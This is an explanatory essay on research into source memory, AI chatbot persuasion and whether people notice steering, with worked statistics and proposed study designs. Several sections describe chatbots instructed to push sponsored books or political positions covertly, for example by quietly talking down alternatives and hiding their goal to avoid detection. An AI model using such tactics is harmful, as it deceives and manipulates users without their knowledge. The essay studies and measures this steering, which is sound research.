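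Adding ideas that nobody raised to the test can help to decide between the two explanations. If Ben wrongly says that one of these ideas came up, he has no real source to remember, so his answer shows how he guesses. If he usually names himself, he has a bias toward claiming ideas. If he names himself and the chatbot equally often, his memory of the chatbot's ideas is probably worse than his memory of his own. According to Hollins and colleagues, people in older experiments usually credited such ideas to someone else, which psychologists call the "it-had-to-be-you" effect.

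Zindulka and colleagues fitted a model of this kind that also used the unfamiliar sentences. They estimated that people who recognised an item remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62%. When people had forgotten the source, they guessed "AI" 43% of the time for ideas and 60% for sentences, so they leaned slightly toward claiming the ideas as their own and attributing the sentences to the AI.

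However, this model gives each person a single guessing rate for all of the ideas. If we apply the two simple equations separately to sentences that participants wrote and sentences that the chatbot wrote, guessing seems to matter much more:

| Source of the sentence | Says "AI" about the chatbot's ideas | Says "AI" about own ideas | d | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 37.7% | 7.6% | 0.30 | 0.11 |
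| Chatbot | 79.3% | 36.0% | 0.43 | 0.63 |

Participants remembered the source of an idea somewhat less well when they had written the sentence themselves, but the difference in their guesses was much larger. People who had forgotten where an idea came from seem to have judged by the sentence, almost always concluding that the idea was theirs if the writing felt like their own. Better memory for their own ideas can't explain this, because someone who remembered nothing and guessed evenly would still have credited the chatbot with half of its ideas, not 38%. A woman who has put the chatbot's argument about evictions into her own words could easily make the same inference.

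### Whether people register that a source is an AI

In the study by Zindulka and colleagues, participants knew when they were using the chatbot. People who are just reading may not pay attention to whether a text comes from an AI. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) tested this at the University of Mannheim in *Who—or What—Told You?* They asked 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz. The participants read short descriptions of six websites, three chosen as examples of AI-written content and three as examples of human-written content. They then read 84 trivia statements, each on a simplified screenshot of one of the sites. In an unannounced test, they saw these statements mixed with 42 new ones and said which were new and which site each of the others had come from.

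The method uses people's mistakes to infer what they remember. Suppose a statement appeared on ChatGPT's site and a reader has forgotten which site it was. If she remembers that it came from an AI, she will guess another AI site, such as Gemini. If she doesn't, she might just as easily guess Wikipedia. But she could pick Gemini by luck, so Metzger and colleagues used a multinomial model to estimate how often people remembered the type of source.

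Metzger and colleagues estimated that people remembered the AI category 0% of the time and the human category 12% of the time. People did remember the statements themselves, with an estimated 0.79 probability of recognising an old one or knowing that a new one was new. The difference between the category estimates is small compared with their uncertainty, so it isn't good evidence that people forget AI sources more readily than human ones. Metzger and colleagues also point out that readers hardly remembered the individual websites either (1% for the AI sites and 5% for the human ones), and may not have paid attention to any source. Nobody had told them to sort the sites by who wrote the content. The study shows that people don't always register whether a source is AI or human when they have no reason to check. They probably often have no reason to check when they read search summaries, but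 less often when they have chosen to open a chatbot.

### Forgetting the source but keeping the message

Forgetting the source of a message can make the message more persuasive if the source was a reason to discount it. In the sleeper effect, a message from a discredited source becomes more persuasive over time. In the 1940s, the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues found that a US Army film had changed soldiers' opinions on some questions more after nine weeks than after five days. They suggested that the soldiers had at first distrusted the film as propaganda, and that this distrust faded faster than their memory of the content. The soldiers may still have remembered the source but stopped connecting it with the message. In a 1953 experiment by Herbert Kelman and Hovland, the effect disappeared when people were reminded who had spoken.

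Later researchers often failed to find the effect. A 2004 meta-analysis by Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found that a message became more persuasive over time when both its arguments and the reason for discounting them had a strong initial impact. The increase was larger when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when they learned the reason for discounting it after the message rather than before.

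It matters whether people learn about the AI before or after they read its arguments. A notice at the top of a chat saying that an AI is writing comes before the arguments, while a debriefing revealing that the chatbot was instructed to persuade comes after them, which is closer to the conditions in which the sleeper effect is strongest. Participants might lower their support for the rent cap after the debriefing, then drift back up over the following weeks. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning participants to be told beforehand, afterwards or only when the study ends, and asking all of them for their view again a month later. They should also ask what participants remember about the source, as some may remember an AI label that was never there (see the next section).

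The AI's effect faded in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, but this doesn't rule out a sleeper effect, because participants were given no notice about the AI that they could later forget. The sleeper effect also requires a convincing message, and people may forget a weak argument from a distrusted chatbot along with its source.

### Adding a source test to a persuasion study

People can remember who wrote an idea without knowing that it changed their view. The woman might correctly say that the eviction figures came from the chatbot but insist that they made no difference to her, even though the views of people who never saw them changed much less. Or she might name the wrong source but be right that the figures changed her mind. Under the sleeper effect, her support could also keep rising after the conversation as she forgets why she once doubted what she had read. Researchers therefore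 need to ask about an idea's source and its influence in separate questions, and score the answers separately.

Researchers could take ten ideas that the chatbot raised first, ten that the woman raised first, either in the chat or in the text box beforehand, and ten that neither of them mentioned. A week later, they would ask her whether each idea came up and, if so, who raised it first. "With AI support" is too vague an answer because it covers both an idea the chatbot supplied and one it only polished. She should also be able to answer that she already knew an idea, since she could have read about evictions long before the chatbot mentioned them.

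The researchers should rewrite all 30 ideas in the same plain style, so that a participant can't rely on recognising the chatbot's style instead of remembering the conversation. In the study by Zindulka and colleagues, 58% of participants said that features of the writing, such as tone, grammar or length, could help them tell who had written something. Rewriting the ideas would also stop a participant from assuming that an idea is hers because she wrote the sentence. The researchers should record which ideas she put into her own words during the chat, because she is most likely to claim those.

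Ten ideas of each kind are too few to estimate one person's d precisely. If a participant credits the chatbot with seven of its ten ideas and three of her own, the estimate of d is 0.40, but its standard error is about 0.2, so her true d could be as low as about zero or as high as about 0.8. With a few hundred participants, the researchers could estimate the average much more precisely and compare it with the average for people who had discussed the rent cap with another person.

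## Testing whether people notice that they were steered

The woman in the rent case could remember that the eviction figures came from the chatbot and still not realise that a tenants' group had told it to win her over. Steering is an AI's attempt to move a person toward a view or choice that someone else has set. If researchers ask her whether the chatbot was steering her, they can easily check her answer against its instructions, which are on file. But she may not have noticed the steering even if she correctly says "yes", because some people suspect every chatbot and will be right whenever one is steering them. Researchers therefore need to ask the same question of people whose chatbot had no such instructions.

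### Choosing a book with an AI assistant

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro tested whether shoppers notice being steered. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, and participants expected to receive the book they chose. A random fifth of the books each person saw were "sponsored", so someone who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

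The shop had five versions. The first was an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. In the second, a chatbot showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and used the catalogue's own descriptions. In the third, the chatbot wrote the descriptions itself and had instructions to push the sponsored book without admitting it. The fourth was like the third, except that participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and those products carried a "Sponsored" label. In the fifth, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people subtly enough to avoid detection.

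Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes saw a list of every book the shop had recommended to them and ticked the ones it seemed to favour.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Share of ticked books that were sponsored | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
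| Chatbot, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| The same, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

The persuasive descriptions had a very large effect on what people chose, while replacing the search page with a chatbot had little effect. The chatbots ran on five leading models of the time, and the results did not differ reliably between them.

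How the chatbots persuaded people may help explain why so few reported bias. The chatbots praised almost every sponsored book, but they also added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did more to play down the others. The experiment did not control when the chatbots used these tactics, so the link may not be causal. If it is, a shopper watching for sales talk would focus on the praise for sponsored books and miss the steering in how the others were described.

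### What the detection score combines

The 17.9% in the table is an average score, not the share of people who detected the promotion. Salvi and colleagues gave everyone who reported no bias a zero. They scored everyone else on the proportion of the books they ticked that really were sponsored. Multiplying the two parts gives the total:

0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179

The score is low mainly because 78% of people said they had noticed no bias. Those who did report bias usually ticked the right books.

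However, the 80.1% probably overstates how well they identified the sponsored books. The score covers only the books a person ticked, so someone who saw three sponsored books and ticked one of them would score 100%. Some people may also have felt pushed without knowing how, and simply ticked the book they had just chosen. If people who reported bias chose sponsored books as often as the rest of their group, that guess would be right 61% of the time under active persuasion, compared with 22% on the search page. Part of the higher accuracy could therefore come from the persuasion leading more people to choose sponsored books.

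The word "bias" is also a problem. In the group with the warning and labels, 60% said they had noticed no bias. It is unlikely that they all missed the labels, though the questionnaire did not ask. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the way the chatbot argued. Some may also have thought that a shop that openly declares its promotions isn't biased. A "no" is therefore poor evidence that someone failed to notice the promotion. It would be better to ask participants whether the assistant was trying to get them to choose particular books.

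### How many would have said yes anyway

All five versions of the shop promoted sponsored books, if only by listing them first. No group shopped without promotion, so we don't know how often people would report bias when there was none (the false-alarm rate).

The ticked books give some idea of it. On the search page, only 24.4% of the books that people ticked were sponsored, when random ticking would give 20%. Suppose that everyone who reports bias either knows which books the shop promoted or ticks at random. The share who know is then:

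(24.4 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 5.5%

So nearly everyone who reported bias on the search page was probably guessing about the books, and roughly one participant in ten may say yes to a question about bias whatever the shop does. By the same calculation, 75% of those who reported bias under active persuasion, or about 17% of the whole group, seem to have noticed the promotion and known what the chatbot was promoting. The figure falls to about 11% of the group if the people who didn't know ticked their own choice instead of a random book.

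We can also use the group with neutral descriptions in place of the missing group and calculate d′, which measures how well people tell two situations apart. It is 0.48 for active persuasion, 0.19 for concealed persuasion and 0.99 with the warning and labels, all of which are low. The difference in reported bias between the concealed and neutral versions was small enough to be due to chance.

Some people weren't swayed, so low detection alone doesn't show that people were swayed without knowing it. But the method used earlier for the rent cap gives a minimum number who were. Under active persuasion, 61 in 100 people chose sponsored books, compared with 27 in 100 who saw neutral descriptions, so the persuasion changed the choice of at least 34 in 100. Only 22 in 100 reported bias. Even if all 22 were swayed, at least 12 in 100 were swayed and didn't report bias.

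The same argument doesn't work for the concealed version. In that version, the persuasion swayed at least 14 people in 100, but 15 in 100 reported bias, and in principle they could include all 14. This is very unlikely, since many of the 15 were probably guessing. To settle the question, researchers should report what share of the people who chose a sponsored book also reported bias.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

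In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested covert arguments about universal basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everyone) and included an unsteered group. Participants were registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota who had already used a purpose-built chatbot for four weeks. In one group, the chatbot then argued covertly against each person's position. The other participants used the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

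The open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 for the covert version. On whether the government should pay every adult $1,500 a month, these shifts were equivalent to 21 and 1 percentage points, respectively.

Velez and colleagues designed the covert arguments to be hard to notice. The chatbot could mention basic income only once per conversation, briefly, and where it fit the topic. A second AI model checked each mention and deleted closing paragraphs where the mention seemed forced. Even after the researchers added news stories and conversation starters about economics for all participants, 40% of the covert group never saw a mention.

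In the final survey, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the chatbot "felt biased" and that it was trying to persuade them. The covert group rated it 0.12 points higher for bias (0.120 standard deviations) and 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them (0.128 standard deviations) than people who had used the ordinary version throughout. The open conversation raised these ratings by 1.28 and 1.55 standard deviations, compared with a chat about autumn.

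Velez and colleagues conclude that participants noticed even this restrained treatment. As a group they did respond to it, but the average doesn't show how many people noticed. A rise of 0.13 points could mean any of the following:

- 13% of people each gave a rating one point higher than they otherwise would have, perhaps moving from "disagree" to "neither".
- About 3% moved all the way from 1 to 5, and nobody else noticed anything.
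- A quarter of people moved up a point, while an eighth moved down because they found the chatbot's remarks on economics helpful.

No one's rating can move more than four points, so the covert arguments must have raised the ratings of at least 3% of people. Allowing for chance, that minimum could be as low as 1%. The average doesn't give a useful upper limit on the percentage of people affected.

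A higher rating also doesn't show that a participant noticed the steering on basic income. She might have given it because she felt that the chatbot was pushing her to use its web search. Researchers could ask everyone to name any subject on which the chatbot seemed to have a view and to say which side it took. If many more people in the covert group than in the control group named basic income and the correct side, that would be good evidence that they had noticed.

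Many people in the covert group also had no steering to notice, because only about half of those who answered the final survey had ever had a conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. If the whole rise came from that half, their ratings went up by about 0.26 points. Researchers need to compare these people with control participants who had similar conversations, not with the whole control group, because people who talk to a chatbot about jobs and money may differ from people who don't.

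The covert group was slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, although their trust in it did not fall detectably and they sent about as many messages. Some may have sensed that something was wrong without thinking of it as persuasion. Or the remarks about basic income may have annoyed them because they had asked about something else.

The effect in the covert group was so small that most people who said the chatbot had not changed their view would have been right, or nearly right. In the book experiment, the persuasion often determined what people chose, so their failure to notice it is more worrying, even though the choice mattered less.

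### Inferring awareness from other ratings

Some researchers draw conclusions about participants' awareness without asking them about it. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate, from 1 to 9, how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. After rating four of the acts, participants discussed each one with a chatbot for five minutes. The chatbot was instructed to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. After rating the other four, participants chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

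When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4. High ratings tend to fall and low ones to rise by chance alone, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

After each chat, participants rated how much they liked the chatbot and how convincing it was. The ratings for the persuasive and neutral chats did not differ significantly, and Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the influence.

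This doesn't follow. People can like someone who is plainly trying to persuade them, and a jury can find a barrister convincing while knowing whose side she is on. Participants who called a chat about cats and dogs convincing may also have meant that the chatbot was pleasant and made sense, in which case equal ratings don't show whether they noticed the other chatbot's purpose.

The lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence of equality, because with 53 people the liking ratings are compatible with a true difference of about half a standard deviation. A participant who had called an act very immoral, and then spent five minutes reading reasons why it wasn't so bad, may well have had some idea of what the chatbot was doing, especially by the fourth time. Teng and colleagues could have checked this by asking participants, but they did not.

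People may find it harder to notice steering by a writing assistant because they are busy with their own text. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that suggested text favouring one side. These participants were twice as likely as those without an assistant to write a paragraph favouring that side, and more likely to hold that opinion in a survey afterwards.

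Most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, explained that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded". *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports much the same result from two further experiments with 2,582 people.

### Telling people about the AI, and about its purpose

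Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped" when his team warned people about the writing assistant's bias, either before or after they wrote.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared two kinds of disclosure. In the study, 1,500 adults in the UK each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot used the most persuasive instructions from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which were to rely on facts and evidence and to hide its goal.

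A third of the participants saw no disclosure. Another third first saw a card saying that they were about to talk to an AI chatbot. The card had an official "AI generated" badge, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell people that they are talking to an AI (a later section covers the law). The remaining third saw the same card with an added warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. The warning named the policy the chatbot would argue for and quoted the instructions, including the one to hide its goal.

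| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the policy (0–100 scale) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Awareness of persuasion (1–7 scale) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Participants who openly disagreed in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

(The awareness figures are estimates from a statistical model. They average three statements, such as "My conversation partner was trying to influence my opinion on the policy".)

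The AI label made practically no difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr decided in advance to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points as negligible, and the data ruled out anything larger. This is much better evidence of equality than the non-significant differences that Teng and colleagues relied on. The label probably had so little effect because people already knew they were talking with an AI chatbot, as 98% of those who saw no label said they had been.

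Showing participants a card that disclosed the chatbot's purpose and instructions cut the shift by about half. The chatbot had no information about which card a participant had seen, so it could not adjust its arguments. We can't tell which part of the card mattered most. People may have reacted to the attempt to persuade them, or to learning that the chatbot would hide that attempt.

All three groups talked with a persuasive chatbot, so this experiment, like the book experiment, has no comparison group without persuasion. The awareness score of 4.6 without any disclosure is above the middle of the scale, but people might give a similar score to any chatbot that discussed a policy with them. The survey had also told everyone that the conversation was on behalf of a campaign promoting the policy. Without a comparison group, it is also unclear how much of the attitude shift came from persuasion.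 If two points of the shift in each group came from something else, such as rating the same policy twice, the persuasive effect fell from about 10.6 points to 4.3, or by more than half.

The score is another reason to doubt that liking a chatbot shows that people haven't noticed it steering them. People who saw no disclosure leaned towards agreeing that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but they still rated their feelings towards it at about 63 on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

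### Remembering a label that was never there

At the end of the survey, 97.8% of people who had seen the AI label without the intent disclosure remembered the label. But 29.5% of those who had seen no label also reported seeing one. They knew they had been talking with an AI, and many probably inferred that they must have seen a label. They seem to have mistaken this inference for a memory, much as people credit themselves with a chatbot's idea because they wrote the sentence expressing it.

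The false memories hardly matter when almost everyone remembers the real label. If 29.5% of the people who forgot it would have said yes anyway, then 97% truly remembered it:

(97.8 − 29.5) / (100 − 29.5) = 97%

They would matter a great deal for a smaller label. If 40% of users said they had seen a line of grey text under the chat window, the same formula suggests that only 15% of all users remembered it. A company that reported the 40% would greatly overstate how many people its label had reached.

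Only 1.4% of people who had seen the plain AI label falsely remembered being told that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. Of those who had been told, 79.1% remembered it at the end of the same survey. About a fifth did not, although they had spent at least ten seconds on the page that said so and a banner had repeated it throughout the chat.

### Knowing about an attempt without resisting it

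In the book experiment, the warning and labels raised the share of people who reported bias from 22.3% to 39.9%, but the share who chose a sponsored book fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%. That fall could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4. The labels may have helped, but they fell far short of cancelling the persuasion. The evidence that a plain AI label has little effect is much stronger.

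People were less likely to notice concealed persuasion than labelled persuasion, but it also swayed fewer of them. Fewer reported bias (14.6% compared with 39.9%), and fewer chose a sponsored book (40.7% compared with 55.5%). A chatbot that has to avoid suspicion can't push as hard. The conversations about basic income followed the same pattern. People rated the open version as far more of an attempt to persuade them than the covert one, and it moved them about ten times as much.

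It isn't obvious why disclosure halved the effect on policy views but made little difference to shoppers, who also knew that the chatbot was promoting certain products. The shoppers may have had less reason to resist. They wanted a book, and a sponsored one might suit them, whereas someone who opposes a policy already has a view to defend. A "Sponsored" label also doesn't reveal that the assistant is talking down the other books. The shopping chatbot also had information about the labels and sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

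The debriefing in the book experiment suggests that the labels didn't tell participants everything that mattered. Salvi and colleagues told participants about the sponsored products and the purpose of the study, then let them reconsider whether to keep their book or take a dollar. The share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion groups, including the one with labels. If the labels had been enough, the drop should have been smaller in that group.

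But most people stood by their choice when they learned what had happened. Of the roughly 150 who had kept their book after the unlabelled persuasion, 26 gave it up for the dollar.

Failing to resist persuasion isn't necessarily a mistake. If the eviction figures are accurate, they are as good a reason to support the rent cap coming from a tenants' group as from a librarian. Once she knows the chatbot's purpose, the woman might reasonably trust it less, check the figures and still change her mind. The smaller shift among people who knew the chatbot's purpose also may not mean that they judged its arguments better. The card didn't help them tell accurate claims from false ones, so some may have discounted both. Others may have understated their change of view in the second rating to avoid looking gullible. Asking for their view again a month later would help show whether the disclosure had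 changed what they believed or only what they were willing to report.

People who know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may also be wrong about whether it succeeded. People who had read the chatbot's instructions still moved 6.3 points on average, and some of them may have thought that recognizing the attempt had protected them. A study of disclosure should therefore ask people both whether the chatbot tried to change their view and whether the conversation changed it.

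### Whether a warning improves detection or only suspicion

The higher awareness among people who saw the chatbot's instructions is hard to interpret, because their ratings may show only that they had read the answer on the card. Similarly, shoppers in the labelled group could tick the right books by remembering the labels, without noticing anything in how the chatbot described the books.

To find out whether a warning helps people to recognise steering, researchers should tell participants that their chatbot may or may not be trying to persuade them. They should give this warning to people with steered and unsteered chatbots alike, and leave a random half of each group unwarned. Suppose the results looked like this:

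| | Steered people who say they were steered | Unsteered people who say they were steered | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 22% | 11% | 0.45 |
| Warning | 50% | 35% | 0.39 |

The warning made people slightly worse at telling the two chatbots apart, because it mostly made them more willing to say they had been steered. Among people with an ordinary chatbot, the share who wrongly said that it had tried to steer them rose from 11% to 35% with the warning. In a study with only steered participants, the warning would have appeared to more than double detection.

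## Testing whether people credit the right cause and the right argument

The woman in the rent case may credit the chatbot's eviction figures for changing her mind when its compliments had more influence. Researchers can ask her what changed her mind, but her answer depends heavily on how they word the question.

### Asking whether something changed a person's mind

In 2017 a polling firm asked 575 Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support Roy Moore, the Republican candidate for the US Senate. Of those voters, 29% said "more likely". In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) explain that people often answer a question about change by saying where they stand, which is called response substitution, so these voters may have meant that they supported Moore anyway.

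Graham and Coppock tested the usual question using the case of Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota who was little known elsewhere. Some participants read a short description of him, including a colleague's accusation of sexual harassment, and said whether the accusation made them more or less likely to support him. Others read the description with or without the accusation, assigned at random. They rated their likelihood of supporting him from 1 to 7, then estimated the rating they would have given in the other group. The difference between the groups' first ratings shows the accusation's actual average effect, while the difference between each person's two ratings shows the effect that person believes it had.

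| | Said the accusation made them less likely to support him | Effect by participants' own estimates | Effect in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 87% | −0.49 | 0.02 |
| Republicans | 24% | −1.07 | −2.01 |

The accusation lowered Cornish's support by about two points among Republicans and had no detectable effect among Democrats, presumably because most of them would not have voted for him anyway. Anyone relying on the usual question would have concluded that it hurt him mainly among Democrats. The groups were small, so the experimental effects could easily be off by half a point, but that is not nearly enough to reverse the pattern. People's own estimates were far from perfect but did show the larger loss among Republicans.

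Ten pieces of information, analysed separately for Democrats and Republicans, gave 20 cases. In 12 of them, the usual question gave an effect in the opposite direction to the experiment. The counterfactual question did so in three, and *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* clarifies that in two of those three neither estimate could be distinguished from zero. Some of the true effects were probably tiny, so the direction of their estimates was partly luck, but that should have made both questions less accurate. The counterfactual estimates still differed from the experimental ones by more than chance would explain in six of the 20 cases.

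Letting people state their opinion first also helps. When Republicans read a list of provisions in the 2017 tax law, 70% said it made them more supportive of the law. Only 30% said so if they had just rated their support for the law. In the experiment, the list had little effect on support in either party.

People can give very inaccurate answers to counterfactual questions about events they care about. After a New York jury convicted Donald Trump in May 2024, more than 60% of his existing supporters in a panel survey said the verdict made them more likely to vote for him. Before the verdict, their answers to counterfactual questions had implied that a conviction would reduce his support among them by about 10 percentage points. Repeated interviews with the same people showed almost no change in their support. Part of the gap between the implied drop and the observed change may be due to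 supporters who already expected a conviction, since the counterfactual questions compared a conviction with an acquittal.

In the rent-cap study, researchers could first ask, "How strongly do you support a cap on rents now, from 0 to 100?" They would then ask, "Suppose you had spent those 15 minutes talking with the chatbot about travel instead. How strongly would you support the cap now?" The second question names a specific alternative that the control group can be given. Suppose people who discussed the cap average 60 on the first question and 55 on the second, while people who discussed travel average 45 on the first. The conversation about the cap raised support by 15 points, but people credit it with only five.

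### Comparing oneself with other people

People tend to think that persuasive messages influence others more than themselves. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this the third-person effect in 1983. If people in a sample say on average that a message influenced them less than it influenced the average person in that sample, at least some of them must be wrong. Any particular person may still be right, because some people are harder to persuade than others.

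That gap doesn't show which answer is wrong. Suppose the conversation about rents moved people by 15 points, and they say that it moved them by 5 and other participants by 14. They are nearly right about other people but greatly underestimate the effect on themselves. If they had said 15 and 24, they would have been right about themselves and overestimated the effect on others. The gap is nine points in both cases. Researchers therefore need to compare each answer with the effect in the experiment, which they can't do in studies of the third-person effect that only collect opinions about influence.

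People may also misjudge which messages are persuasive. In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between pairs of messages. The message people rated as more persuasive did persuade more in 58% of them, a rate he could not distinguish from guessing. Yet a 2007 meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, had found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes.

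Both findings can be true because one is about differences between people and the other is about differences between chatbots. Suppose one chatbot argues from evidence and another flatters. With either chatbot, the people who find it more convincing also change their views more, so ratings and persuasion are positively correlated across individuals. But people might rate the flatterer as more convincing on average even though it changes their views less. A developer who used the ratings to choose the more persuasive chatbot would then pick the wrong one.

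*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* made the more useful comparison, between versions of the AI. The strong link between how much people said they had learned and how far their attitudes moved did not extend to behaviour. The correlation between reported learning and the effect on signing a petition was −0.15 across 15 versions in one experiment and −0.16 across eight in the other. With so few versions, a moderate link in either direction remains possible, but nothing suggests that what people said they learned explained why they signed.

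### Comparing stated reasons with choices

Researchers can check people's reasons more directly when they make many similar choices. If a woman keeps choosing the quieter of two homes, even when it is smaller and has a worse kitchen, she must be giving traffic a lot of weight. In the simplest model, the probability that she chooses home A over home B is:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−V)), where V = w₁(A₁ − B₁) + w₂(A₂ − B₂) + … + w₉(A₉ − B₉)

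A₁ and B₁ are the two homes' scores on the first attribute, and w₁ is the weight she gives it. Researchers compute the nine weights that best predict her choices and compare them with the weights she reports.

This is essentially how Morris and colleagues obtained the correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films, although they also fitted models of people who take shortcuts. About half of the participants who chose homes used only one attribute, so they could get a perfect correlation by naming it. When people who used only one attribute were excluded, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. Correlations for observers who had seen the same choices were 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films than for the people who had made them. Individuals ranged from perfect accuracy to worse than chance, and questionnaires about how well people understood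 themselves did not predict who would do well.

Earlier research was less encouraging. In a 1971 review of studies of judgement, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein concluded that people overestimate the weight they give to minor factors and underestimate how far they rely on a few major ones. Morris and colleagues, who found that only 40% of their participants weighed up all the attributes, object that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s assumed everyone does. A wrong model of how people decide can produce the wrong weights and make an accurate report look like an error. The form of the question also matters. In work published around 1990, Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty found that many people could pick out their own fitted weights from a set that included other people's, even if they could not state them well.

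The newer evidence is better, but its method doesn't suit the rent cap case, because a woman changes her mind about the cap once, not 100 times, and researchers can't fit nine weights to a single change. Flattery also isn't listed alongside the chatbot's arguments for her to consider. To check her reasons, researchers need to vary what the chatbot does.

### Varying the chatbot's tactics

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to four versions of the chatbot. One gives evidence about rent caps, one compliments the user on her thoughtful questions, one does both and one does neither. Compared with the version that does neither, evidence alone moves people six points further toward supporting rent caps, flattery alone moves them four points further, and the two together move them ten points further. Evidence therefore accounts for 60% of the added movement and flattery for 40%.

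The researchers then ask people who received both tactics to divide the credit. On average, these people give 90% to the evidence and 10% to the flattery, overstating the evidence's share by 30 percentage points. A correlation would miss this error because, with only two tactics, it is perfect whenever people put them in the right order. Morris and colleagues avoided a similar problem by also measuring the average distance between reported and fitted weights, which was 0.12 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1.

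The direction of the error could help explain it. If people report whatever sounds like a good reason, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, they should give evidence too much credit. If they exaggerate minor factors, as Slovic and Lichtenstein found, they should divide the credit too evenly, perhaps 55% to 45%.

Researchers should also let people credit "something else", since a chat with neither tactic may still change views. People whose chatbot never flattered them should answer the same question. If they give flattery 8% of the credit, the 10% given by people who were flattered is little evidence that they noticed its effect. Outside observers should read the transcripts and divide the credit too, to check whether participants do any better than they do.

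The 60% is an average, and a correct average can hide many wrong answers. Suppose that, of 100 people who each move 10 points, evidence alone moves 60 and flattery alone moves 40. All 40 people moved by flattery credit the evidence, and 40 of those moved by evidence credit the flattery. Evidence still gets 60% of the credit overall, although 80 of the 100 people are wrong. The 30-point error is therefore a minimum for the group's average error in this example, not a measure of how wrong each person is. The answers of people who move much further than others should also count for more in the average.

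The true shares are hard to estimate precisely. With 500 people in each of the four groups and a standard deviation of 20 points in changes of view, the estimated share for evidence would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. If the two effects were three and two points instead of six and four, the margin would be about 25. Small effects are likely when the versions differ only in style. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 message design choices, including whether to tell a story or present both sides, and found small average differences in persuasiveness.

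### When tactics interact

Dividing the credit between flattery and evidence makes sense only if their effects are additive. Flattery might make people more willing to listen to evidence, so that the two together do more than the sum of their separate effects. Or either one alone might persuade everyone who can be persuaded. The table shows how many points each version would add in these cases.

| | Effects add up | Tactics reinforce each other | Tactics overlap |
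|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Evidence only | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Evidence's share of the combined effect | 60% | 38% to 75% | 33% to 100% |

When the tactics reinforce each other, evidence adds 6 points by itself but 12 when the chatbot already flatters people. Its share of the 16 points is therefore 38% or 75%, depending on which tactic we count first. Someone could reasonably give evidence 75% of the credit, but 90% is at least 15 percentage points too high. When the tactics overlap, even 100% is defensible, because evidence alone would have had the full effect.

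The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over the possible orders. It credits evidence with nine of the 16 points, or 56%. Participants have no reason to use this rule, so researchers shouldn't mark them wrong for giving a different share.

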